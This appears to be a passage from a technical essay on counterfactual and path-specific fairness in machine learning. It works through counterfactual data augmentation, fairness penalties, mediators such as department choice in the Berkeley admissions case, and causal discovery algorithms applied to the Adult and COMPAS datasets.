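If the modeller knows that X = 2A + U, the borrower with A = 0 and an income of 0.5 gets a copy with A = 1 and an income of 2.5. The copy keeps the original repayment of about 0.5. Another borrower with the same U but A = 1 has an income of 2.5 and repays about 2.5. Their copy has A = 0, an income of 0.5 and a repayment of about 2.5.

The augmented data now contain two kinds of row for people with U = 0.5. Rows with A = 0 and an income of 0.5 have repayments of about 0.5 and 2.5, in equal numbers, and so do rows with A = 1 and an income of 2.5. The average is 1.5 in both cases. For any U, the average is U + 1, and since U = X − 2A, least squares gives

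Ŷ = X − 2A + 1.

If A changes from 0 to 1, X rises by 2 and the term −2A falls by 2, so the shift is zero.

The same reasoning applies to any causal model in which a record determines U exactly. Each person with a given U appears once with each value of A, either as themselves or as a copy. The two sets of rows therefore contain the same people's outcomes, so their average outcomes are equal, and a model flexible enough to learn those averages will make the same prediction for both.

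FairLearning would produce the same predictor in this example, because regressing Y on U also gives U + 1. The averaging formula from Zhou and colleagues would too. The mean squared error rises by 1, as their theorem on the error added by fairness predicts.

The model must be able to use A as an input, but Sharmanska and colleagues train their classifier without it. If the regression in the example used only X, training on correct copies would give Ŷ = 0.5X + 0.5, with a shift of 1. As with the red cars, the model needs a person's group to use their income correctly.

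### Copies that assume the wrong effect

Suppose the modeller believes that A raises income by 1 when the true effect is 2. The borrower with A = 0 and an income of 0.5 gets a copy with an income of 1.5. The borrower with A = 1 and an income of 2.5 also gets a copy with an income of 1.5.

1. A record and its copy always have the same value of X − A. For the first borrower it is 0.5 in both rows, and for the second it is 1.5. In general it equals U plus the person's real A.
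2. The outcome in both rows is U plus twice the person's real A, plus noise.
3. Every person appears once with each value of A, so the A in a row is unrelated to both of these quantities. Least squares therefore predicts Y from X − A alone.
4. The slope is the covariance of X − A with Y divided by the variance of X − A. U has a variance of 1 and A has a variance of 0.25, so the slope is (1 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 1.2. The averages of X − A and Y are 0.5 and 1, which makes the intercept 0.4.

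The fitted predictor is Ŷ = 1.2(X − A) + 0.4. When A really changes from 0 to 1, X rises by 2, so X − A rises by 1 and the prediction rises by 1.2. Compared with flipping, the modeller has halved the error in the assumed effect but removed only 40% of the shift in the prediction.

The same calculation works for other assumed effects. In the table, the extra error is how much the mean squared error on real records exceeds that of the most accurate predictor.

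| Assumed effect of A on X | Fitted predictor | Shift | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attribute flipping) | X | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2(X − A) + 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 (correct) | X − 2A + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4(X − 3A) + 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

A modeller cannot find the right effect by comparing accuracy. If they tried several values and kept the one with the smallest error on real records, they would choose zero, which is attribute flipping. Assuming an effect of 3 overcorrects, so the same person would receive a lower prediction with A = 1 than with A = 0.

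Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on the average shift that inaccurate copies can cause in their averaging method. If no copy is wrong by more than ε, and the model's predictions change by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the limit is Lε. Copies that assume an effect of 1 are wrong by 1, and the predictor X has L = 1, so the limit is 1. Averaging gives X − A + 0.5, whose shift is exactly 1. The limit is useful only to someone who knows how large ε is, and measuring ε would require the true copies.

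### What a correct copy requires

The small example has one feature and one number to get right. A real record may have dozens of features, and the modeller has to know three things about them.

The modeller must first know every descendant of A. Suppose the lender also records savings, Z = X + V, where V is another independent standard normal variable. Savings have no effect on repayment, and an ordinary regression would ignore them. If the modeller corrects income in the copies but not savings, least squares gives 0.5(X − 2A) + 0.5Z + 0.5. The regression now uses savings because they still reflect each person's real group, which helps to predict their real outcome. When A really changes, savings rise by 2 and the prediction rises by 1, so leaving savings uncorrected undoes half of the correction.

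The size and form of each effect matter too. In the tax example, being a local added 0.2 to a person's income, so Bob's income of 0.9 became 0.7 in his copy. But if immigrants earn 0.5 on average and locals 0.7, an equation that multiplies a local's income by 1.4 fits those averages equally well. Bob's copy would then earn 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64.

Finally, the copy must keep the person's own background values. A copy with the other group's average income would describe a typical member of that group and lose what was particular to the individual. In the examples so far, subtraction recovers U, but this isn't always possible. Zuo and colleagues simulated 3,000 people using an equation for X with two background variables, one of which changes the size of A's effect, so two people could have identical records but different copies. Zuo and colleagues could compute each copy by putting the other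 value of A into the equation, because they had generated the background values themselves.

A causal graph shows which variables are descendants of the protected attribute, but data augmentation also requires the rest of the causal model. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) considers it impractical to assume that modellers know the rest.

### Which outcome should the copy have?

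So far every copy has kept the original person's outcome, which is standard practice. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes the usual method as adding (x′, y) for every record (x, y), and Maughan and colleagues, Sharmanska and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all do the same.

Sharmanska and colleagues justify it for cases where a causal graph shows that A does not affect the outcome. The person's outcome would then have been the same in the other group, so the label on the copy is correct. This holds in the red car example, because race has no effect on accidents.

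In the small example, A affects the outcome. The borrower who repaid about 0.5 would have repaid about 2.5 with A = 1, so a copy that keeps the 0.5 has a false label. If every copy instead had its true counterfactual outcome, every row would again satisfy Y = X + noise, and least squares would return Ŷ = X, with the original shift of 2. The more accurate dataset produces the unfair predictor because it includes the effect of A on repayment.

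Zhou and colleagues therefore give a different reason for keeping the original label. A fair predictor must treat a record and its copy alike, so the training data should give them the same target, even though the best prediction for the copy on its own might be different. They prove that, if the copies are correct, the best fair solution from training on the augmented data is the same as the one their averaging formula gives. Keeping the label also means the modeller doesn't need an equation for Y.

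Counterfactual fairness does not require the modeller to keep the original label, though. If both rows had the outcome the person would have had with A = 1, the result would be X − 2A + 2. With the outcome under A = 0, it would be X − 2A. Both have a shift of zero. Keeping the original labels gives an average of these two results weighted by group size, so the constant is 1 when the groups are equal and would be 1.6 if 80% of people had A = 1.

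The choice of labels matters to a lender. If prejudiced employers cause one group to default more often, training on the original labels puts everyone's predicted risk between the two groups' real risks. Training on labels that describe a world without the prejudice would lower everyone's predicted risk, and the lender would underestimate its losses in the group that still faces prejudice. Creating these labels would also require an equation for how prejudice affects default, whereas the original labels are already in the data, which is the main reason they seem neutral.

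### Generators that start from a graph

When the graph is known but the equations are not, neural networks can estimate the equations. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses a neural causal model, which replaces each structural equation with a neural network that takes the same direct causes as inputs. In the paper's assumed graph, A and U are independent and both affect X.

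Their method trains two networks. The generator takes a value of A and a random value of U and produces features X. The abduction network takes a real record and produces values of U that could have led to it. To make a copy, the method runs a record through the abduction network, then gives the resulting U and the other value of A to the generator.

Training compares distributions using a kernel-based distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical. It pursues four aims:

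- For each value of A, the generated features should have the same distribution as the real ones.
- The combinations of X, A and U should have the same distribution whether U comes from random draws or from the abduction network.
- If the networks convert everyone to the same value of A, the resulting features should be distributed like those of the people who really have that value. This follows from the assumption that nothing affects both A and X.
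- Each copy should stay close to the original record. This aim is optional.

The last aim is included because many different models can satisfy the first three equally well, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Preferring the nearest copy is an assumption about people, much like assuming that an effect is additive. If the modeller gives this preference too much weight, the copies will stay too close to the originals, which amounts to underestimating A's effect.

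*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also uses a generative model to make its copies, and states that its success in reducing bias depends on the causal model it assumes. Generative models reduce the number of equations that people have to write by hand, but the modeller still has to supply the graph and choose among models that fit the data equally well.

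Estimated copies can still be useful for training. Zhou and colleagues trained a generator on the law school survey and used it to simulate students, with sex as the protected attribute, so they knew each student's true copy. They kept the true copies for the final measurement and made every method estimate its own copies. One method trained a model on the estimated copies with the original outcomes, then averaged the predictions for each student and their copy. It had smaller errors and smaller shifts than FairLearning or the symmetric method from Zuo and colleagues.

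Training on the copies probably helps because an inaccurate copy can look unlike any real record, and a model trained only on real records may predict badly for it. The trend was similar in simulations based on the Adult data. However, the network that estimated the copies was the same type as the one that simulated the people, so the estimates began from nearly the right structure. A lender working with real applicants would not have that advantage.

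### Penalising the difference instead

The modeller can also leave the training data as they are and add a penalty to the training objective whenever the model treats a record and its copy differently. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, write the penalty for one person as

|f(X(a), a) − f(X(a′), a′)|,

where f is the predictor and X(a) stands for the features the person would have if A were a. They illustrate it with a model in which race affects education (X₁), education affects salary, and salary affects the type of car a person buys (X₂). Changing A by 1 changes each of these by 1. A linear predictor of salary with weights W₁ on education, W₂ on the car and W₃ on race then has a penalty of |W₁ + W₂ + W₃|. To avoid the penalty, the weight on race must cancel the other two.

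In the small example, a linear predictor wX + vA + c has a shift of 2w + v. Suppose training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the square of this shift. Substituting 2A + U for X turns the predictor into wU + (2w + v)A + c. The best value of w is 1, and writing s for the shift, the part of the objective that remains to be minimised is

0.25(2 − s)² + λs².

The minimum is at a shift of s = 2 / (1 + 4λ), which is 2 when λ = 0, 0.4 when λ = 1, and about 0.05 when λ = 10. The shift approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it, and Zhou and colleagues note that methods of this kind can't guarantee perfect counterfactual fairness for the same reason. By setting λ, the modeller can choose how much accuracy to give up, which augmentation with correct copies does not allow in this example.

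A penalty needs no outcome for the copy, but it doesn't avoid the label problem. As λ grows, the predictor approaches X − 2A + 1, the same predictor that augmentation produces with original labels. Errors in the copies also have the same effect as in augmentation. If the copies assume an effect of 1, a very large λ leads to 1.2(X − A) + 0.4, again with a shift of 1.2. If the copies are flipped records, the predictor X already has a penalty of zero, so the penalty doesn't change it.

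In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) train a generator to learn how the descendants of A would be distributed under another value of A, then use a penalty to enforce fair predictions. They prove that the method achieves counterfactual fairness, but according to Zhou and colleagues the guarantee applies only if the estimated counterfactuals are good.

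Kher and colleagues also use a penalty in the second stage of their method. They object that earlier penalties mostly compare average predictions, which can be equal even when the distributions differ, as with two normal distributions that have the same mean but different spreads. Their penalty therefore compares whole distributions, using the same kernel-based distance as their generator.

They tested it on a synthetic insurance dataset of 5,000 records and a real crime dataset with 1,794 training records and 200 test records, and compared it with an earlier penalty from Vincent Grari and colleagues. They trained with several values of λ and fitted a line to the results for each penalty. The new penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on average.

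Both lines used copies from the new generator, so the comparison supports the penalty but provides little evidence about whether these copies are better than those from other generators. The fairness score also depends on generated copies, so it can make an unfair predictor look fair if the generator underestimates the effect of A. For example, the predictor 1.2(X − A) + 0.4 has a true shift of 1.2, but an auditor who tested it on copies that assume an effect of 1 would measure a shift of zero.

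## What if only some effects of the attribute are unfair?

Every method so far tries to remove the whole effect of the protected attribute A, but sometimes people object to only part of it. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. As Loftus and colleagues recount, individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had applied more often to the most selective departments, which made the overall figures look like discrimination.

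In a causal graph of this case, sex (A) affects the choice of department (D), which affects admission (Y). If committees also prefer men to women who apply to the same department, the graph has a direct arrow A → Y. Many people would call the direct effect discrimination but accept the effect through D, because applicants choose their own departments.

Plain counterfactual fairness forbids gender from affecting a prediction, whether directly or through the applicant's choice of department. Suppose a college trains a model that uses only the department. A man and a woman who apply to the same department always get the same prediction. But a woman who chose a selective department might have chosen a less selective one if she had been a man, and her prediction would then have been higher. The model therefore fails the criterion, just as a model that deducted points from women would.

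### Direct and indirect effects

The department is a mediator, a variable that carries part of the attribute's effect on a later variable. We need a nested counterfactual to separate that part from the rest, in which the attribute takes one value along some arrows and another along the others. Y(a′, D(a)) is the decision an applicant would get if the committee treated them as having A = a′, but they had applied to the department they would choose with A = a.

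For example, suppose 70% of men and 30% of women apply to a department that admits 60% of applicants of either sex. Everyone else applies to a department that admits 30% of men and 20% of women. Assume that nothing else affects both the choice of department and admission. If committees treated women as they treat men, but women still chose the same departments, the admission rate for women would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39. We can calculate the rates for other combinations of committee treatment and department choice in the same way.

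| Committee treats applicants as | Applicants choose departments as | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| women | women | 0.32 |
| men | women | 0.39 |
| women | men | 0.48 |
| men | men | 0.51 |

The direct effect of changing A from a to a′ is the average of Y(a′, D(a)) minus the average of Y(a, D(a)). For women, this is 0.39 − 0.32 = 0.07. The indirect effect is the rest of the change, 0.51 − 0.39 = 0.12, and the two add up to the total effect of 0.19.

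If we start from men instead, the direct effect of being treated as a woman is 0.48 − 0.51, a loss of only 3 points. The discrimination happens in the department that most women choose and most men avoid, so it hurts women more than it would hurt men. Anyone who reports a direct effect therefore has to say whose department choices they held fixed.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) connects nested counterfactuals to the law. A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". For a female applicant, this means changing her sex in the employer's eyes while keeping the qualifications she has as a woman. The figure of 7 points comes from this comparison.

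With several mediators, there are more than two paths to separate. A path-specific effect is the part of the attribute's effect that travels along a chosen set of paths. To calculate it, we set the attribute to its new value along those paths, keep the old value along the others, and compare the outcome with the one we get when all paths have the old value.

### Extending the criterion to one applicant

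Loftus and colleagues extend counterfactual fairness to chosen paths. In their example, an applicant's funding, F, depends on both their department and their sex. They accept any effect that passes through the department, including its effect on funding. They reject the direct effect of sex on funding and the direct effect of sex on the prediction. The criterion then requires

P(Ŷ(a′, F(a′, D(a)), D(a)) = y | A = a, D = d, F = f) = P(Ŷ(a, F(a, D(a)), D(a)) = y | A = a, D = d, F = f).

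The department has the value D(a) on both sides, so it never changes. Suppose women have A = 1, D measures how competitive a department is, F is in thousands of dollars, and

D = A + U₁ and F = 10 − D − 2A + U₂.

A woman applies to a department with D = 3 and has funding of 6, so her background variables are U₁ = 2 and U₂ = 1. Changing only the unfair effects of her sex gives a man in the same department with funding of 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. Changing all the effects gives her ordinary counterfactual copy, a man in a less competitive department, with D = 2 and funding of 9.

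A predictor satisfies the extended criterion if it uses only the department, U₂ and the funding the applicant would have in that department under each value of A. For this applicant, the funding inputs are 6 as a woman and 8 as a man. Both inputs would stay the same if she were a man in that department, so the prediction would not change.

Kusner and colleagues had already sketched a simpler version in the supplement to the original paper. It holds a feature at its observed value whenever the feature lies on no unfair path. The two versions agree in this example, but the simpler one cannot keep the fair part of a feature's effect when the feature lies on both fair and unfair paths.

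### Labelling variables instead of paths

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables so that modellers do not have to judge every path. A resolving variable is one that the attribute A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the department an applicant chooses. A proxy is a descendant of A that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a name on a CV.

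Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptic's view, in which every path from A to the prediction is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. In the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A NIPS reviewer asked how a proxy differs from a variable that is simply not resolving. The difference matters for variables that are neither resolving nor proxies. If funding is neither, the path A → F → Ŷ is a problem in the sceptic's view but acceptable in the benevolent view.

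In the funding example, with the department as the resolving variable, a linear predictor can use funding (F) only if it also uses sex (A). Being a woman lowers funding by 2, so the predictor has to add 2 back, which gives this applicant 6 + 2 = 8. If the college withholds sex from the model, the model has to drop funding altogether, including the acceptable part that comes from the department. As in the red car example, a model may need the attribute to correct for it.

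For proxies, Kilbertus and colleagues require the distribution of predictions to stay the same when an intervention changes the proxy. If a name P shifts a recruiter's rating X by βP, a predictor that uses X − βP meets this requirement. Intervening on a name is easier to imagine than intervening on race. But the test compares whole populations, and Loftus and colleagues object that opposite effects on different individuals can cancel out.

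Labeling variables is also less precise than labeling paths. Suppose teachers discourage girls from mathematics, and this later affects their choice of department. The path runs from sex to advice to department to admission. Because the department is a resolving variable, it blocks this path too, and the teachers' discrimination counts as resolved.

### Constraining the effect or correcting the person

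Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the presence of path-specific effects that somebody has judged unfair, and they limit those effects while fitting the model:

1. Choose the unfair paths and find a formula that estimates their combined effect from the data.
2. Fit the model to the data as closely as possible, subject to that effect lying within a narrow range around zero. The fitted model describes a "fair world" close to the real one.
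3. For each new person, use only the features whose distributions the constraint left alone. Average over the values that the other features could take in the fair world.

The third step is necessary because new applicants come from the real world, so their features still carry the unfair effect. However, the woman with funding of 6 would then get a prediction averaged over many possible levels of funding, so the college would lose any information her own funding provides about her.

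Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending with the COMPAS data. For illustration, they treated the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and the direct effect as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas leaving race out lowered it to 64.0%. In the Adult income data, they judged both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status to be unfair. Removing both effects lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%.

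*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the person's features instead of averaging over them. The method infers the background variables from the record, then recomputes the features with A set to a baseline value only along the unfair arrows. With men as the baseline, the applicant's funding becomes 8 and her department stays the same. In this linear example, the method uses the same information as Loftus and colleagues' method and the sceptic's version of Kilbertus and colleagues' method, so the three differ mainly in how they handle more complicated equations.

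For those, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks. They also penalize differences between groups in the inferred background variables, because a poorly fitting equation can leave some of A's effect in them. On the Adult data, with nearly the same graph as Nabi and Shpitser's, the corrected predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps, 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000. Chiappa and Gillam equate that last figure with a dummy classifier, which always guesses the more common outcome. By that standard, the constrained model's 72% is no better than a dummy classifier's accuracy.

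They also tried the method on Berkeley data for 4,526 applicants, after altering the records to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy. One that used only the fair path could reach 67.9%, and their method reached 67.1%. This is a useful check because they added the discrimination themselves and so knew which path it took. In the Adult data nobody knows the true effects, so the accuracy figures can't show whether the corrected predictions are fair.

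### PC-fairness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, give a definition that includes most of the earlier causal criteria as special cases. The name stands for path-specific counterfactual fairness. A modeller makes two choices: a set of paths π, and a set of facts O about the people concerned. The effect is

P(Ŷ = y with A = a′ along π and A = a elsewhere | O = o) − P(Ŷ = y with A = a everywhere | O = o),

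where both probabilities refer to what would happen under the interventions. The predictor is fair if the difference is zero, or approximately fair if its size is at most some threshold τ.

| Criterion | Facts O | Paths π |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | none | all |
| Direct discrimination | none, or A | A → Ŷ |
| Indirect discrimination | none, or A | paths through features that the law does not justify using |
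| Counterfactual fairness | A and X | all |
| Individual indirect discrimination | A and X | paths through features that the law does not justify using |

Wu and colleagues say nobody had studied the criterion in the last row before, probably because it was hard to define and compute. Their list does not include Kilbertus and colleagues' proxy criterion, which intervenes on a proxy instead of on A.

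### When the graph is not enough

An effect is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Path-specific effects often aren't identifiable, even when the graph is correct.

A hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two variables, can mask direct discrimination. Suppose applicants who are strong in mathematics are more likely both to choose a selective department and to get in, but the college has no record of their mathematical ability. If women apply to that department only when they are very well prepared, the women who apply will be stronger than the men. The department could then admit 30% of each sex while rejecting women more often than equally prepared men. Equal admission rates within departments, as at Berkeley, are evidence against direct discrimination only if there is no confounder of this kind.

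An effect can also be unidentifiable, even if nothing is hidden, when a variable lies on both a fair and an unfair path. Wu and colleagues call this a witness variable. Suppose sex can affect whether pupils take a science or an arts track at school, and the track affects which entrance exam they sit. In both sexes, half the pupils take each track and 90% sit the matching exam. The college rejects anyone whose exam doesn't match their track and admits everyone else. Suppose also that we consider the track's direct effect on admission fair, but its effect through the exam unfair.

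At least two models fit these facts equally well: one in which no pupil would have taken a different track had their sex been different, and one in which every pupil would have. If we change a pupil's sex only along the path from sex to track to exam to admission, nothing happens in the first model, and 90% of pupils still get in. In the second, the exam usually matches the track the pupil would have taken, while the college still sees the track they did take, so only 10% get in. The path-specific effect is either zero or a loss of 80 percentage points. We can't determine which from any amount of data on sex, tracks, exams and admissions, because that would require seeing the same pupil's track under both sexes.

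Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden confounder if possible. Failing that, a modeller can limit the effect along a larger set of paths that includes the unfair ones, provided that this effect is identifiable. This works only if the effects along all those paths have the same sign, because otherwise they could cancel. A modeller can also calculate bounds on the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, calling this "redefining success".

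Knowing the structural equations also solves the problem, because they determine what each person's track would have been. But the data on tracks fit both models, so the equations would have to come from somewhere else.

### What this does to data augmentation

An ordinary counterfactual copy comes from running the causal model once with the other value of A. When only some paths are unfair, one run may not be enough. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college admissions graph in which race, A, affects educational opportunities, E. Opportunities affect college preparation, M, and the admissions test score, T, and preparation also affects the score. An admissions committee might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but reject the path A → E → T, which could reflect test coaching or cultural bias.

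To put numbers on this, suppose

E = A + U₁, M = E + U₂ and T = 2E + M + U₃.

An applicant with A = 0 has E = 1, M = 2 and T = 5, so all three background variables equal 1. If A were 1, their opportunities, E, would be 2. To change race only along the rejected path, we compute the score with E = 2 but preparation with E = 1. Preparation, M, therefore stays at 2, and the new score is 2 × 2 + 2 + 1 = 7.

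| Paths along which race changes | Preparation | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 5 |
| A → E → T | 2 | 7 |
| A → E → M → T | 3 | 6 |
| both | 3 | 8 |

The model could not produce the altered record, with its score of 7, from this applicant's background variables. A generator that turns A and U into a complete record in one step, such as the one from Kher and colleagues, could not make it either. The modeller needs a separate equation or network for each arrow that might have to carry a different value. If the college later changes its mind about which paths are fair, the modeller has to remake all the copies.

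The modeller must also decide which race to put in the altered record. Suppose the college's model uses only race and the test score. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' illustration, race changes only along A → E → T, so the altered record keeps A = 0 but has a score of 7 instead of 5. To pass, the model must give the same prediction for both scores within the same group. The same argument applies to every other score, so no model whose predictions rise with the score can pass.

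If the college treats the direct arrow from race to the prediction as unfair too, the altered record has A = 1 and a score of 7. The model can then use T − 2A, which is 5 for both records. Path-specific fairness is therefore not simply a weaker version of counterfactual fairness. Accepting an extra path as fair can make the criterion harder to satisfy, because the model can no longer use the direct arrow to cancel an unfair effect elsewhere.

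### Who decides which paths are fair?

A correct causal graph shows which paths exist, but someone still has to judge which are acceptable. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), that judgment depends on the domain and on what the variables mean there. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a fitness test that men pass more often than women. The test may be a fair basis for hiring construction workers but not accountants, even though the graph is the same for both jobs.

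The fitness test is defensible because strength matters for construction work, whether or not people can choose how strong they are. The usual defence of the Berkeley admissions depends instead on choice. Kusner and colleagues accept the higher rejection rate among women if applicants controlled which department they applied to. This resembles a view in political philosophy that Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) call responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*. The view starts from equal opportunities and allows departures that result from people's own responsible choices.

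The case against the exception is that applicants' choice of where to apply was not entirely free. The researchers who first analysed the Berkeley data, quoted by Loftus and colleagues, wrote that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward fields that are more crowded and less well funded. Loftus and colleagues argue that applicants have some say in where they apply, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the shortage of role models. Luck egalitarianism, which Tang and colleagues describe as a form of the responsibility-sensitive view, would also limit inequalities that come from brute luck. The same four researchers wrote both Kusner and colleagues' defence of the exception and Loftus and colleagues' case against it, a year apart.

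I find the case against stronger for some mediators than for others.

For illustration, Nabi and Shpitser treated the path through prior convictions as fair, but convictions partly reflect where the police patrol. In the policing example from Kusner and colleagues, allowing that path would bring the effects of heavier policing back into the prediction.

A single arrow can also combine effects that should be judged differently. The arrow from sex to department covers both what applicants prefer and what teachers advised them to do. A modeller could add advice to the graph as a separate mediator and accept only the rest of the arrow, but would need to know how much the advice changed each person's choice. Adding detail also creates more paths to judge. If A affects ten features, and each feature affects all the later ones and the prediction, 1,023 paths lead from A to Ŷ. Kilbertus and colleagues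 call judging every path "tedious in practice". Different discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, can also produce graphs with different paths.

Even the direct path is not always unfair. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a college might want to consider race directly for affirmative action while blocking the effect of cultural bias in tests. Nabi and Shpitser suggest that affirmative action could mean increasing the effect along chosen paths.

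The choice of which paths count as fair is open to abuse. A lender that wants to keep its existing model can call more of the paths fair, and if it calls all of them fair, every predictor passes. An auditor checking a claim of path-specific fairness therefore needs to see the list of accepted paths and the reasons for each.

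## Can data show which causal model is right?

An auditor who reviews a list of accepted paths also relies on the causal graph that contains them, and in most of the examples so far, someone assumed the graph rather than learning it from data. A lender with millions of records may be unable to learn the graph from them, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. Even someone who knew the true graph and could run any experiment could not work out the structural equations that counterfactual copies depend on.

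### Graphs that fit the same data

Suppose a lender records a protected attribute A, income X and savings Z. All three are correlated, but among people with the same income, A and savings are unrelated. Three graphs would produce this pattern:

- A → X → Z
- A ← X ← Z
- A ← X → Z

In all three graphs, income is the only link between A and savings, so A and savings are independent among people with equal incomes. Valério and colleagues use the same three to explain equivalent graphs, which imply exactly the same independences between variables. The lender therefore can't tell them apart with tests of independence, however many records it collects.

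In the first graph, income and savings both descend from A, so a predictor that uses them unadjusted will usually be unfair. In the other two, neither descends from A, so the lender can use both in any way without making the predictor unfair.

Data can rule out some graphs. In A → X ← Z, income is a "collider", meaning that two arrows meet at it. If this graph were right, A and savings would be unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same income, because savings must help to explain whatever A doesn't explain about someone's income. In the lender's data, A and savings are related in the whole population but unrelated among people with the same income, which rules this graph out.

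Common knowledge can rule out more graphs. Income can't change the race a person was born with, so if A is race, the arrow must run from A to X. The other arrow must then run from X to Z, because the reverse would create a collider at X, so only one graph remains.

Data can't always show which causal model is right. If sex affects both occupation and working hours, and one of those two also affects the other, the data fit either direction. An analyst who accepts the effect of sex through occupation but rejects the effect through hours needs to know which direction is correct.

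More records can't show which causal model is right if both models produce the same distribution of data. In the first model, X is a standard normal variable and Z = 0.5X + noise, where the noise is normal with a variance of 0.75. In the second model, Z causes X instead, so Z is standard normal and X = 0.5Z + noise, with the same noise variance. Both models produce two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, so their data have the same distribution. But if somebody's X were raised by 1, their Z would rise by 0.5 in the first model and stay the same in the second.

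The number of candidate graphs also grows very quickly with the number of variables. There are 25 for three variables, 543 for four and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*. A computer that checked a million graphs a second would need about 130,000 years to get through the ten-variable ones.

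### How causal discovery works

Causal discovery algorithms avoid checking every graph. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, compare several of them on data that fairness researchers often use. One of the oldest, called PC after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works roughly like this:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Delete the connection between two variables if they are independent, or become independent once some set of other variables is held fixed.
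3. Look for variables X and Y that are both connected to C but not to each other. If holding C fixed was not needed to make X and Y independent, C is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
4. Direct any other connection that has only one possible direction left, because the reverse would create a cycle or a new collider.

The connections left undirected are those whose direction differs between equivalent graphs. The output is therefore a partially directed graph that represents a set of candidate graphs.

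The supplement to *Causal Discovery for Fairness* describes three alternatives to PC, including Fast Causal Inference (FCI) and Greedy Equivalence Search (GES). FCI starts the same way as PC but allows for hidden confounders, and it uses extra symbols to mark connections that a hidden confounder might explain. GES scores graphs on how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. It adds connections one at a time until the score stops improving, then removes them one at a time until the score stops improving again.

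LiNGAM, the third, finds the direction of every arrow, but it needs the stronger assumptions that effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. If we regress an effect on its cause, the residual is independent of the cause. If we regress the cause on the effect, the residual is usually not independent of the effect, so we can tell which variable is the cause. With normal noise, the residual is independent of the regressor in both regressions, as in the calculation with X and Z, so we can't tell the direction.

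Binkytė and colleagues tested whether algorithms could recover a known causal graph from 100,000 simulated records with six variables. With normally distributed noise, PC, FCI and GES each directed four edges correctly and left three undirected, and more records would not have let them direct the rest. LiNGAM directed every edge but got the graph wrong. When the researchers switched to uniform noise, LiNGAM recovered the true graph. They could not use it on the Adult or COMPAS data because those datasets mix categorical and numerical variables.

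All these methods make assumptions that social data may well violate. PC, the algorithm that Valério and colleagues use, assumes, among other things, that there are no hidden confounders, that there is no selection in who gets into the data, and that effects never cancel out exactly, which is called "faithfulness". Suppose being a woman lowered pay directly by $1,000 and raised it by $1,000 through education. Sex and pay would be uncorrelated, and PC would delete the direct arrow between them, which is the discrimination an auditor is looking for. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a modest sample near-cancellation can look the same.

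### Different algorithms, different verdicts

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran PC, GES and FCI on the same columns of the Adult data to see whether race, sex, age or marital status has a path of directed arrows to salary. PC's graph had a direct arrow from sex and several indirect paths, through variables such as marital status and weekly hours. GES's graph also had a direct arrow from sex, but no path from race. In FCI's graph, only marital status had a fully directed path to salary. None of the four attributes had such a path in all three graphs.

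An analyst who ran only GES might report that race does not affect salary. Zanna and colleagues warn against this conclusion. The result shows only that one algorithm, given these columns, did not identify a path from race to salary. A missing path in FCI's output is even weaker evidence of no effect, because FCI leaves an arrow's direction open when it cannot determine it.

Whether an algorithm finds a direct effect of sex on income also depends on choices made before it runs. When Binkytė and colleagues ran the same three algorithms on the Adult data, they left out race and relationship status and specified which variables came earlier in time. None of the three found a direct arrow from sex to income, though PC and GES both find one in Zanna and colleagues' graphs from the same survey.

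On the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues used five variables: race, sex, age, prior convictions and reoffending. The estimated total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph. They also estimated an indirect effect that they considered discriminatory, which runs through age and sex but not through prior convictions. In one of the graphs compatible with PC's output, this effect was 0.096 against non-white defendants. Reversing the arrow between race and age changed it to −0.064, in favour of non-white defendants.

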